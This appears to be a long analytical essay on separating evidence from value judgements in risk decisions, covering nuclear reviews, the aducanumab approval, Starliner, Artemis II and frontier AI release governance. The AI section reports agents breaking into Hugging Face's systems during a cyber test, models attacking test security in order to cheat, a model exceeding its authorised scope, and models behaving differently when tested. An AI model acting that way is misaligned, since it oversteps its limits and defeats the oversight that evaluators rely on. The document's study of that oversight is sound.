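The reactors at the Pickering A power station had only one emergency shutdown system, while later reactors had two. In the early 1970s analysts studied what would happen if reactor power rose and that system failed. They concluded that the reactor would be seriously damaged but very little radioactive material would escape. By the end of the decade the study was out of date, and a select committee on energy asked for a new one. Ontario Hydro, which ran the reactors, refused, and the regulator saw no need to insist. One reason given was that the available methods couldn't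 produce reliable answers.

After Chernobyl, the review's commissioner, Kenneth Hare, ordered the study. Senior officials at Ontario Hydro objected that the results would be too uncertain. When Hare didn't change his mind, a senior manager argued that the study was unwise because it would predict consequences like Chernobyl's. A scientist at an American laboratory told Fraser that the study was politically foolhardy. Ontario Hydro eventually cooperated, and the results were much more favourable than some of the experts had feared.

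The good result doesn't justify the earlier refusal, since nobody knew what the study would find. Poor methods can be a reason to distrust an answer, but if the company's own experts suspected a disaster, the company also had reason to improve the methods or add a second shutdown system. By leaving the accident out, the company and the regulator avoided discussing whether a second system was worth its cost. This is one insider's account, and Fraser thought the regulator gave the public too little say. He still agreed with the review's overall findings, but complained that the report's short main conclusion, which called the risk of a serious accident "very remote", sounded more certain than the rest of the report.

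The question at Yucca Mountain was narrow from the beginning. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* notes that the government spent billions of dollars assessing permanent disposal at one site, while many people thought it should have assessed temporary storage and debated whether a permanent repository was the right solution. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had judged surface storage acceptably safe well into the next century, but nobody had fully compared the costs and risks of continuing it for decades. Many opponents also asked whether it was fair to send the waste to a region that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site, a question that better data on corrosion couldn't have answered. Congress was entitled to choose one site for study, but a favourable assessment of that site couldn't show that it was better than the alternatives.

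### Shrader-Frechette on expert judgement

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette criticised the science at Yucca Mountain ten years before the board's letter. The Department of Energy had just evaluated the site and reached favourable conclusions on every factor it considered. Shrader-Frechette (1992), in *Risk Estimation and Expert Judgment*, examined four assumptions behind work of this kind:

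- Studies lasting a decade or less can support predictions for 10,000 years.
- Models of the site are reliable even if nobody has confirmed them in the field.
- Simplifications in the models don't seriously misrepresent the site.
- The samples are numerous and typical enough to represent it.

She accepted that scientists can't work without expert judgement, but objected that the department's experts often gave no limits of error and were overconfident. For example, some researchers used crushed rock to measure how well the mountain would hold back radioactive material. The waste would pass through intact but fractured rock, which is less likely to trap it, so these tests probably made the site look safer than it was.

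Shrader-Frechette's warning came from Maxey Flats in Kentucky, a burial site for waste that was less radioactive. A geologist studied the wells there for ten days, found them dry and concluded that water hardly moved through the ground. Others watched the wells for a year and saw some fill. Scientists who relied on a simple theory about the rock predicted that the waste would stay in place for centuries, but plutonium left the site within several years of its opening. Shrader-Frechette admits that the two sites differ in many ways. Even so, Maxey Flats is good evidence that a short study and a convenient simplification can mislead competent people.

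Most of the faults she found are scientific, and a reviewer can report them without deciding what risk is acceptable. Whether crushed rock behaves like intact rock, for example, is a question of fact. Deciding that the difference is too small to be worth checking involves a value judgement.

Shrader-Frechette herself sometimes draws conclusions too quickly from the evidence. She writes that an event with an annual probability of one in a million would be "virtually certain" during the repository's lifetime, although its probability over 10,000 years is only about 1%. That may well be too high for a nuclear waste site, but this is an objection to the size of the risk and doesn't make the event virtually certain.

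She also concludes that nobody could at the time defend any permanent repository scientifically, because the regulations required precise predictions over thousands of years, which geologists can't make. The department's 14 peer reviewers partly supported her, writing that standard statistical methods couldn't quantify the uncertainty in forecasts of volcanic activity and movements of the earth's crust. But her conclusion depends on how much precision the law demands. The rule later written for Yucca Mountain requires a "reasonable expectation" of safety instead of proof, so a site that failed the earlier standard could still meet this one.

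### How later reports revised the 1983 division

According to *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, the Red Book called for agencies to write guidelines, independently of any particular assessment, for choosing between plausible assumptions. For example, an agency might decide always to assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose unless there is good evidence against it. Assessors would then find it harder to pick an assumption because it gave a convenient answer.

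Later committees kept the distinction but wanted analysts and decision-makers to work together more closely. In 1994 the National Research Council advised the two groups to cooperate in summarising uncertain results, so that decision-makers would know how cautious an estimate they were choosing.

In 1996, *Understanding Risk* went further and called for decision-makers and the people affected to help formulate the problem before the analysis began. It said scientists should get the science right and also get "the right science", meaning research that bears on the decision. It described a dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, an industrial city that already had two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and several contaminated sites. When a company proposed a plant for cleaning polluted soil, the state planned to assess only the additional risk from that plant. Residents objected that the city already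 bore more than its share of pollution, and the EPA's regional office agreed to assess the total risk. That assessment required scientists, but they wouldn't have done it without hearing from the residents.

Early involvement also helped when evidence was missing. In 1992 and 1993 the EPA invited interested groups to negotiate limits on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. The negotiators found that nobody knew enough about the quality of untreated water in different regions, so they proposed provisional limits and a second rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the data. They agreed to reconsider the limits a few years later.

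The National Academies' 2009 report *Science and Decisions* made early planning a more formal step. Officials would first discuss their goals and options with assessors and other interested groups, and the assessors would then turn the result into a plan of work. The report asks for a written account of the reasons for these early choices. It also warns against studying one part of a problem in great detail while neglecting another. If people are worried about a chemical in both food and water, a simpler study of both may be more useful than an elaborate study of water alone. Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008) noted that the proposed framework kept the Red Book's core and mainly changed the first and last steps.

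None of these committees wanted scientists to choose the acceptable risk. The National Academies wrote in 1996 that no analysis can show whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for each of two people. But officials who help frame the questions can also steer an assessment away from unwelcome answers, the kind of influence the 1983 committee wanted to prevent. A written plan makes such steering easier to detect, as long as people outside the agency can read it.

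### What an imperfect separation can still do

Rudner's and Douglas's arguments count against the claim that an assessment is free of values, but they don't show that assessors might as well make the whole decision. An auditor has to judge which of a company's customers will probably pay their debts, but that doesn't mean the finance director could just as well do the audit.

With the radioactive waste, for example, the analyst could give the regulator all four doses and explain which consignment each one represents. If the regulator chose the 99% level, critics could object to that choice without disputing the physics, and they would know who had made it. Choosing before seeing the results would be better still, because nobody could then pick the level because it gave 19 mSv. If the analyst has to choose because no rule exists, the analyst can say so, and the regulator can accept or change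 the choice.

Analysts can't report every choice in a study, so they should concentrate on those that could change the decision. To recognise these choices, analysts need to know what the officials are deciding, which is a good reason for the early discussions that the later committees recommended. Analysts can also overlook their own assumptions. Outsiders with different interests are more likely to notice them, as Chester's residents did.

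This defence is limited because exposing a value judgement doesn't make anyone reconsider it. In Ontario, the select committee asked for the missing accident study in 1980, but the company and the regulator left it undone until after Chernobyl. A recorded choice gives critics something specific to challenge, but someone with authority over the assessors has to be willing to act on the challenge.

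## Three disputed decisions: a drug approval and two crewed spaceflights

Experts and officials who clash over a decision may disagree about the evidence, how much doubt is acceptable, or which question they are answering. These disagreements are easy to confuse during the argument, but three cases have left enough of a record to separate them: the US approval of an Alzheimer's drug in 2021, the return of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024, and the flight of Artemis II around the Moon in 2026.

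### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When Biogen later analysed the fuller data, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined about 2% faster than those on placebo. Biogen argued that the results differed because fewer ENGAGE patients had received the full course of the high dose.

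The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a committee of outside experts to review the evidence on 6 November 2020. The draft questions in FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee (PCNS) Meeting* (2020) described EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness and PRIME, a small early study, as supporting evidence. Members could vote yes, no or uncertain. BioSpace (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* (2020) report the results.

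| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME provide supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that it affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the evidence, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that it works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

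The members answered the first question but also objected to it. They rejected the idea that they could view one trial apart from the other, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. They had good reason, because a company that runs two trials and presents the better one has about twice the usual chance of a false positive. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020) reports that the members also accused the agency of bias in how it presented the analyses.

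The FDA's own staff disagreed too. Its clinical reviewers found EMERGE highly persuasive, while its statistician, Tristan Massie, saw no compelling evidence that the drug slowed the disease and called for another trial. According to RAPS, everyone at the meeting accepted that patients badly needed a treatment, and the dispute so far was about the evidence.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug by a different legal route, accelerated approval. This route lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA acknowledged that it was still uncertain whether aducanumab slowed patients' decline, and based the approval on the reduction in amyloid, which was clear in both trials.

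The FDA never asked the committee whether less amyloid made a benefit reasonably likely, and one of its officials had told the members that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. The committee's third vote came closest to this question, and nobody voted no. But a drug can remove plaques without helping the patient, and several earlier drugs had lowered amyloid with no clear benefit.

Three of the committee's members resigned within days of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it probably the worst drug approval in recent American history. The approval did not strictly contradict the committee's votes, since the committee had judged whether the drug worked and the FDA had ruled on whether it was reasonably likely to work. The agency could also defend accepting more doubt for people with a fatal disease and few options. But it changed the question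 after the committee voted, so it had no independent advice on the question that decided the approval, though it could have reconvened the committee to get that advice.

If aducanumab didn't work, patients would face its risks and expense for no benefit. About a third of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling that showed up on scans, mostly without symptoms, and Biogen first priced the drug at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for it only in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and end the confirmatory trial, which therefore won't show whether the drug helped. Biogen said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness, and it stopped selling the drug that November.

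### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on its first crewed test on 5 June 2024, expecting to stay about eight days. As they approached the station, the capsule's computers shut down five of the small thrusters that steer it. Four later recovered, which allowed the capsule to dock. It was also leaking helium, the gas that pressurises the thrusters' propellant.

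Engineers spent the summer testing whether the thrusters would work on the way home. In New Mexico, they ran a thruster on the ground through two simulated trips to the station and five trips back, and it lost thrust much as the ones in orbit had. A Teflon seal had swollen and partly blocked the flow of oxidiser. But when NASA test-fired the capsule's own thrusters in late July, they all worked normally except the one that had never recovered. One that had dropped to 80% of its rated thrust was back to 98%.

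The ground test had therefore revealed a plausible cause, but not when the problem would return. Propellant turning to vapour in the heat could also reduce thrust, and the engineers didn't know how much each effect contributed. *Starliner's uncertain future*, in The Space Review, quotes Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, as saying that the swollen seal "upped the level of discomfort".

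Boeing said it remained confident in the capsule and cited about 100,000 computer simulations, after first giving the figure as a million. Neither number provides much assurance if the simulations all contain the same error about how a hot thruster behaves. *Inside the Tense Decision Between NASA and Boeing to Send Starliner Home* (Urrutia, 2024) reports that Boeing trusted its model of how the thrusters would degrade, while NASA's team saw limitations in it.

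Ken Bowersox, who ran NASA's space operations, said people who worried about what they didn't know estimated the risk as higher. Some invented figures show how this could change the decision. Suppose that the chance of losing the crew is 1 in 1,000 if the model is right and 1 in 20 if it is wrong:

- Someone 99% sure of the model gets 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 1 in 670.
- Someone 90% sure gets 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 1 in 170.

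If another spacecraft could bring the astronauts home at a risk of 1 in 300, the first person would choose Starliner and the second would not. Both want the safer option, so they disagree about the evidence, not about how much risk to accept.

NASA could instead bring Wilmore and Williams home on SpaceX's next Dragon capsule. Dragon would have to launch with two empty seats, which meant removing two astronauts from that flight and keeping Wilmore and Williams in orbit until early 2025. Dana Weigel, who managed the station programme, told reporters that Boeing knew its own capsule but couldn't compare the two options, and that it would be unfair to ask it to.

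On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. NASA (2024) explained that "the uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. Expert concurrence is part of NASA's formal process for accepting a risk. If no Dragon had been available, the same evidence might have justified flying the crew home on Starliner. Earlier that month Bowersox had said that "reasonable people could pick either path", depending on how they saw the uncertainty (Florida Media Now, *Crew Return On Dragon Next Year Among Possible Contingency Plans*, 2024).

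It was also somewhat unclear who had to prove what. The Spokesman-Review reports that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that sat in on the meetings, praised NASA for demanding proof that the return was safe instead of making dissenters prove that it was dangerous. But early in the mission, Stich had described the plan as bringing the astronauts home on Starliner. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that the panel later saw a significant difference between working to prove the capsule safe and ruling it out until it was proven safe. If the tests are inconclusive, people taking the first approach may keep testing until they find a reason to fly, while those taking the second will use the other spacecraft.

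The empty capsule landed on target in New Mexico early on 7 September. Two steering thrusters ran hotter than expected and one of a different type failed, but The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that none of this would have prevented a safe return with a crew. Stich still thought NASA had made the right decision, because the agency had not been confident in the thrusters beforehand.

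In February 2026 NASA published an independent investigation that was much more critical of the earlier decision to launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and NASA and Boeing had never fully understood why. Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's administrator two months earlier, told staff in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that the rationale for flying a crew had therefore been inadequate. He also described the pressure from more than thirty scheduled launch attempts. Witnesses recalled a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

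Stich had described the last technical meeting in the summer's debates as tense, though not a shouting match. However, one witness told the investigators that there had been "yelling in meetings", according to Wattles in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*. Engineers who expect to be shouted at may keep their doubts to themselves, although people can shout and still reach a sound conclusion.

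NASA now classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. In a June 2026 audit, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the agency's Office of Inspector General found that the classification had taken 21 months and that NASA had initially been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. Aerospace America reported that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown when the investigation was released. Starliner's next flight will carry only cargo and could be as much as a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

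### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA plans to send astronauts back to the Moon in a capsule called Orion. Its heat shield is made of blocks of a material called Avcoat, which should char and wear away evenly during re-entry. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in late 2022, charred material broke away in more than 100 places. According to Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis Program Hits Another Delay*, NASA and its contractors had run more than 1,000 ground tests on samples of the shield's materials before that flight, and none had revealed this problem.

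NASA eventually concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat and cracked it. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and descended again. Between the dips the heating eased, so the porous char that normally lets gas escape formed more slowly, but the material was still hot enough to produce gas. The many earlier ground tests didn't reveal the problem because they used stronger heating.

About 200 samples from the shield supported this explanation. Some areas of Avcoat were permeable enough to let gas out, and Solar Daily reports that these areas had lost no char. This is a useful check because a good explanation should also account for where the damage didn't happen.

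The next flight, Artemis II, would carry four people, and its heat shield was already installed. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (NASA OIG, May 2024) described two options, changing the shield's design or changing Orion's path through the atmosphere. In December 2024 NASA chose to keep the shield and shorten the part of the re-entry that had caused the trouble. Later capsules would get more permeable Avcoat. Officials argued that they could now reproduce the cracking on the ground, and that even on Artemis I the cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature.

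NASA therefore had to judge whether a shield with a known weakness would protect the crew on a different path. That judgment didn't require anyone to believe the shield was as good as its designers had intended.

An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former space shuttle flight director, had reviewed the investigation during 2024. In *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, Hill says that two people on the team were at first strongly opposed to flying the shield as built. He says the depth of NASA's testing persuaded them, and that the team agreed unanimously on every conclusion after arguing over the report "sentence by sentence". The sceptics' change of mind deserves some weight. But NASA had not published the team's results when it announced its decision, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Identifies Root Cause of Orion Heat Shield Char Loss* noted at the time, so outsiders couldn't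 check what had persuaded them.

Some experts outside the agency remained opposed. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had spent years researching heat shields, argued that NASA still couldn't predict how cracks would start and spread, and that tests on small samples couldn't show how a whole shield would behave. He and NASA disagreed about the strength of the evidence. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had worked on the independent review, said this was not a shield NASA would want to give its astronauts, but he thought the agency understood the problem well enough to fly. He shared much of the critics' unease about the hardware but found the remaining doubt acceptable.

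NASA could have flown the new path without a crew first, which would have addressed many of Camarda's objections. But the flight would have used up a rocket and a capsule and delayed the programme, probably by years. No one could determine from the cracking or the ground tests whether the extra confidence was worth the lost hardware and the delay.

The Starliner report came out about six weeks before Artemis II launched, and reporters asked Isaacman whether the same failings affected the Moon mission. He said they didn't, because NASA had developed Artemis in a more traditional way and he had sent in extra reviewers. But the type of development contract is little help in predicting whether Avcoat, the heat shield material, will crack. A better reason for confidence was that engineers had traced the heat shield's damage to a cause they could test, which they had not managed to do with Starliner's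 thrusters.

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April with its crew safe. In its first assessment, NASA (2026) reported that much less char had broken away than on Artemis I, in smaller pieces, and that the heat shield had performed as engineers expected from ground tests. WRTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online* reports that Isaacman rejected online claims of serious damage, which were based partly on dark patches in photographs. NASA planned to cut samples from the shield and X-ray it over the summer, which would show any cracks that hadn't reached the surface.

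One safe flight is very weak evidence if it is counted only as a pass or fail. It can rule out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence, by the formula for tests with no failures. The condition of the shield is much better evidence, because NASA had predicted it and the prediction could have been wrong.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

A decision is sound if it was reasonable given the alternatives and what the people making it knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort. Because the outcome also depends on luck, Artemis II's safe return did not prove Camarda wrong, nor did Starliner's safe landing prove that NASA was too cautious.

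Suppose careful managers approve flights with a 1 in 500 chance of disaster, and careless ones approve flights with a 1 in 50 chance. We don't know which kind approved a particular flight and think the two equally likely. Flights are safe 99.8% of the time under careful managers and 98% under careless ones, so learning that this flight was safe raises the probability that its managers were careful only from 50% to 50.5%.

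A disaster is stronger evidence, because it is ten times as likely under careless managers as under careful ones. It would raise the probability that the managers were careless from 50% to 91%. But if only one manager in ten is careless, it would raise that probability from 10% to only 53%. People tend to ignore how little an outcome can show about a decision. In a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people rated a doctor's decision to operate more highly if the patient lived, even though the odds beforehand were the same.

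NASA's decision to launch Wilmore and Williams on Starliner was worse than its decision about how to bring them home, although they survived both. NASA launched them with thruster problems that it did not understand, when it could have delayed the flight and investigated further. In August it knew more about the danger and used a safer way home that was available. They would probably have survived a return on Starliner too, even at the more pessimistic risk of 1 in 170 in the earlier example.

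Treating a good outcome as proof can also lead to later mistakes. Starliner reached the station on its second uncrewed flight, in 2022, despite three failed thrusters. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), Isaacman complained that investigators of the early flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as an unexplained anomaly. After Artemis I, by contrast, NASA spent about two years investigating the heat shield even though the capsule had returned intact.

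Aducanumab's withdrawal doesn't show that the FDA was wrong to approve it, since a useful drug can fail because insurers won't pay for it. Some later evidence supports the agency's reliance on amyloid. In 2022 a large trial found that lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, slowed patients' decline by 27%. But the FDA didn't have that result when it approved aducanumab in 2021, and a favourable result for a different drug can't make up for the agency's failure to ask its advisers about the surrogate.

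Outcomes are much more informative when there are many of them. If an agency approves 200 flights and puts the risk of each at 1 in 500, it should expect 0.4 disasters. Four disasters would be strong evidence that its estimates were too low, because if they were right, the chance of four or more would be less than 1 in 1,000. NASA has flown one crew on Starliner and one on Orion, so for now anyone judging these decisions has to rely on what the agency knew at the time.

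## Who assesses and who decides before an AI system is released

Before NASA flies a crew, engineering and safety officials who don't report to the programme's manager must agree. A company that builds *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually tests its own model, judges the results and decides whether to release it. The company doesn't need a licence from an American regulator first. Outsiders did more of the testing during 2026 but gained little power over whether a model is released.

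### Advisers and executives inside the companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who does what at the company. Staff test new models for abilities that could lead to "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. In each area, a model crosses the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of danger. A model over the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one over the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

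A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's arrangement resembles the division of work at Yucca Mountain, but its advisers are less independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms, chooses their chair and can decide without them. Their job is also broader. The nuclear board graded the evidence and left policy-makers to say how much doubt was acceptable, whereas OpenAI's advisers must say whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which requires them to judge how much risk is acceptable. A chief executive who reads only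 "we recommend release" can't tell whether the advisers found strong evidence or accepted weak evidence. The advisers have to give their reasons, which should help if they separate the strength of the evidence from their judgement of acceptable risk.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2, from 2024, gave the final decision about safeguards to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3, from February 2026, relies heavily on the *risk report*, a developer's published argument about how much risk its AI models pose and why. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company must also explain why it is continuing development and release. If its reasons depend partly on what other companies are doing, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent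 body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report.

GovAI found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required an outside review only if Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted and the model was "highly capable", which was a very high bar. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. This is an improvement, because a company that chooses its own reviewers can choose sympathetic ones. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate provisions on selecting reviewers, giving them access and deciding what they cover.

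The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case when a model reaches a listed level of dangerous capability. Staff have to argue that they have reduced the risk to a manageable level, and an internal governance body must find that argument adequate before the model goes on general release. "Adequate" here covers both the strength of the evidence and what the decision requires, as it did when a panel called the Yucca Mountain evidence adequate.

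### Risk on top of everyone else's risk

Companies also disagree with the public, and sometimes with each other, about which risk to measure. A model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds beyond that of models other companies have already released. If users can already get instructions for attacking a power grid from a rival's model, a second model that provides them adds less danger than the first did.

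Suppose ten companies each add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, making 2% in total. Each can truthfully say that if it stopped, the chance would still be 1.8%. If all ten go ahead for that reason, the public faces a 2% chance, even if every company considers that unacceptable.

GovAI explains that Anthropic's policy allows the company to warn in its risk report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. The warning would at least give governments a reason to step in, while a company that stopped alone might reduce the overall risk very little. A release alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic thinks the overall risk is acceptable.

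OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one, since a company can stay slightly ahead of a rival whose standards keep falling.

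### What "cannot rule out" commits a company to

An AI model can have abilities that its testers fail to find. Better instructions or tools may bring them out months later, so a single test shows only the minimum the model can do. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law, OpenAI says it has therefore treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they were, even without direct evidence.

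Nobody can rule out a capability completely, so this rule needs a cut-off. Suppose reviewers think there is a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold. They have a test that would expose such a model 80% of the time and would never wrongly flag a weaker one. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is over the threshold becomes:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.06/0.76, or about 8%

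A second, independent test of the same quality that also found nothing would reduce the chance to about 1.7%. Whether that is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If lacking necessary safeguards would be 50 times as bad as having unnecessary ones, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance is above about 2%, so one clean test would be too few but two would be enough. If it would be 500 times as bad, the cut-off would be about 0.2%, and even two clean tests would not be enough. OpenAI's governance framework contains no such figure.

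Even without a number, the rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to treat a model as ordinary. It also gives a company less to gain from poor testing, because a test that could easily miss a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

But the rule only determines which safeguards a model needs. Using it to decide whether those safeguards are good enough would prevent every release, because nobody can rule out that a safeguard will fail. OpenAI therefore goes back to asking whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

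### From doubt to release in 27 days

OpenAI applied the rule to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's autonomous work for dangerous actions, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

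Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused only certain training, for two weeks, after a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, and a large training run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI may have regarded its new requirements as the Critical standard, but the post describes individual protections and gives no general test for whether they are good enough.

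OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, so the rewrite was not in itself suspicious. But OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November, some weeks after the release of a Critical model.

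On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a protected web browser and took full control of a protected operating system.

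OpenAI's definition of Critical requires a model to do this in "many" well-protected systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level instruction. Going from a browser and an operating system to "many" took some judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

The evidence about safeguards is harder to interpret. OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, a large improvement over 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making 26 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, monitors risky accounts more closely, and limits who can use the most advanced cyber abilities. The refusal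 rate alone doesn't measure how well all these safeguards work together.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would do what its agents had done to Hugging Face. It gave models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests, since 30 tests without an attempt would still be consistent with a rate of nearly 10%. It also depends on whether other opportunities to cheat resemble this one, which OpenAI modelled on a failure it already knew about. OpenAI cautions that the figures apply to the test conditions and not to normal use.

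The "cannot rule out" finding led to a delay, more evidence and stronger safeguards. OpenAI, which had built the model, then concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm and accepted the remaining risk. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI made a different decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was shelving the model's planned October public release because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The main concern about GPT-6 Astra had been how much damage it could do, which a company can limit by restricting who uses a dangerous ability. Restricting users helps much less if the model exceeds its instructions, because a trustworthy customer could cause harm by accident.

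OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that the company will sometimes refuse a release even when that hurts its own interests. The decision didn't stop the whole GPT-6.1 series, as OpenAI published safety information for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. Without the company's reasoning, outsiders can't tell how badly Astra did or how well it needed to do to be released.

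### What government testers will and won't vouch for

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. When the UK government set up its institute in 2023, it said that the institute was not a regulator, that its tests were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to designate any system "safe".

The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. They described the work as preliminary and warned against taking the results as a sign that any system was safe or fit for release. The American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, was renamed in 2025. It concentrates on demonstrable national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

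These cautions are reasonable. Testers who get a model to break into a protected server have shown that it can, but if they fail after three weeks, a criminal with three months might still succeed. A government test can therefore give a company good reason to delay a release, though a clean result is much weaker support for going ahead. If a company announces only that a government institute tested its model, customers learn very little about how safe the model is.

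Developers might also train a model, deliberately or not, on the questions it will face. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method for hiding the questions from the developer. William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum of Google DeepMind write that with this method "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, where the questions themselves may be dangerous or secret. Hidden questions make it harder to prepare a model for the test, though the model may still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

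The *International AI Safety Report* separates evidence from decisions more strictly than the companies do. More than 100 experts contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and governments nominate an advisory panel. The report summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on how well safeguards work, but it doesn't recommend policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for better evidence. The second edition, from February 2026, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

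The report is similar to the IPCC's work on climate change. A minister can learn from it that clean test results are weaker evidence than they look, and then decide whether to require stronger evidence. The report doesn't cover whether a particular model is ready for release, so it can't replace a review of that model.

### Companies decide and regulators can step in

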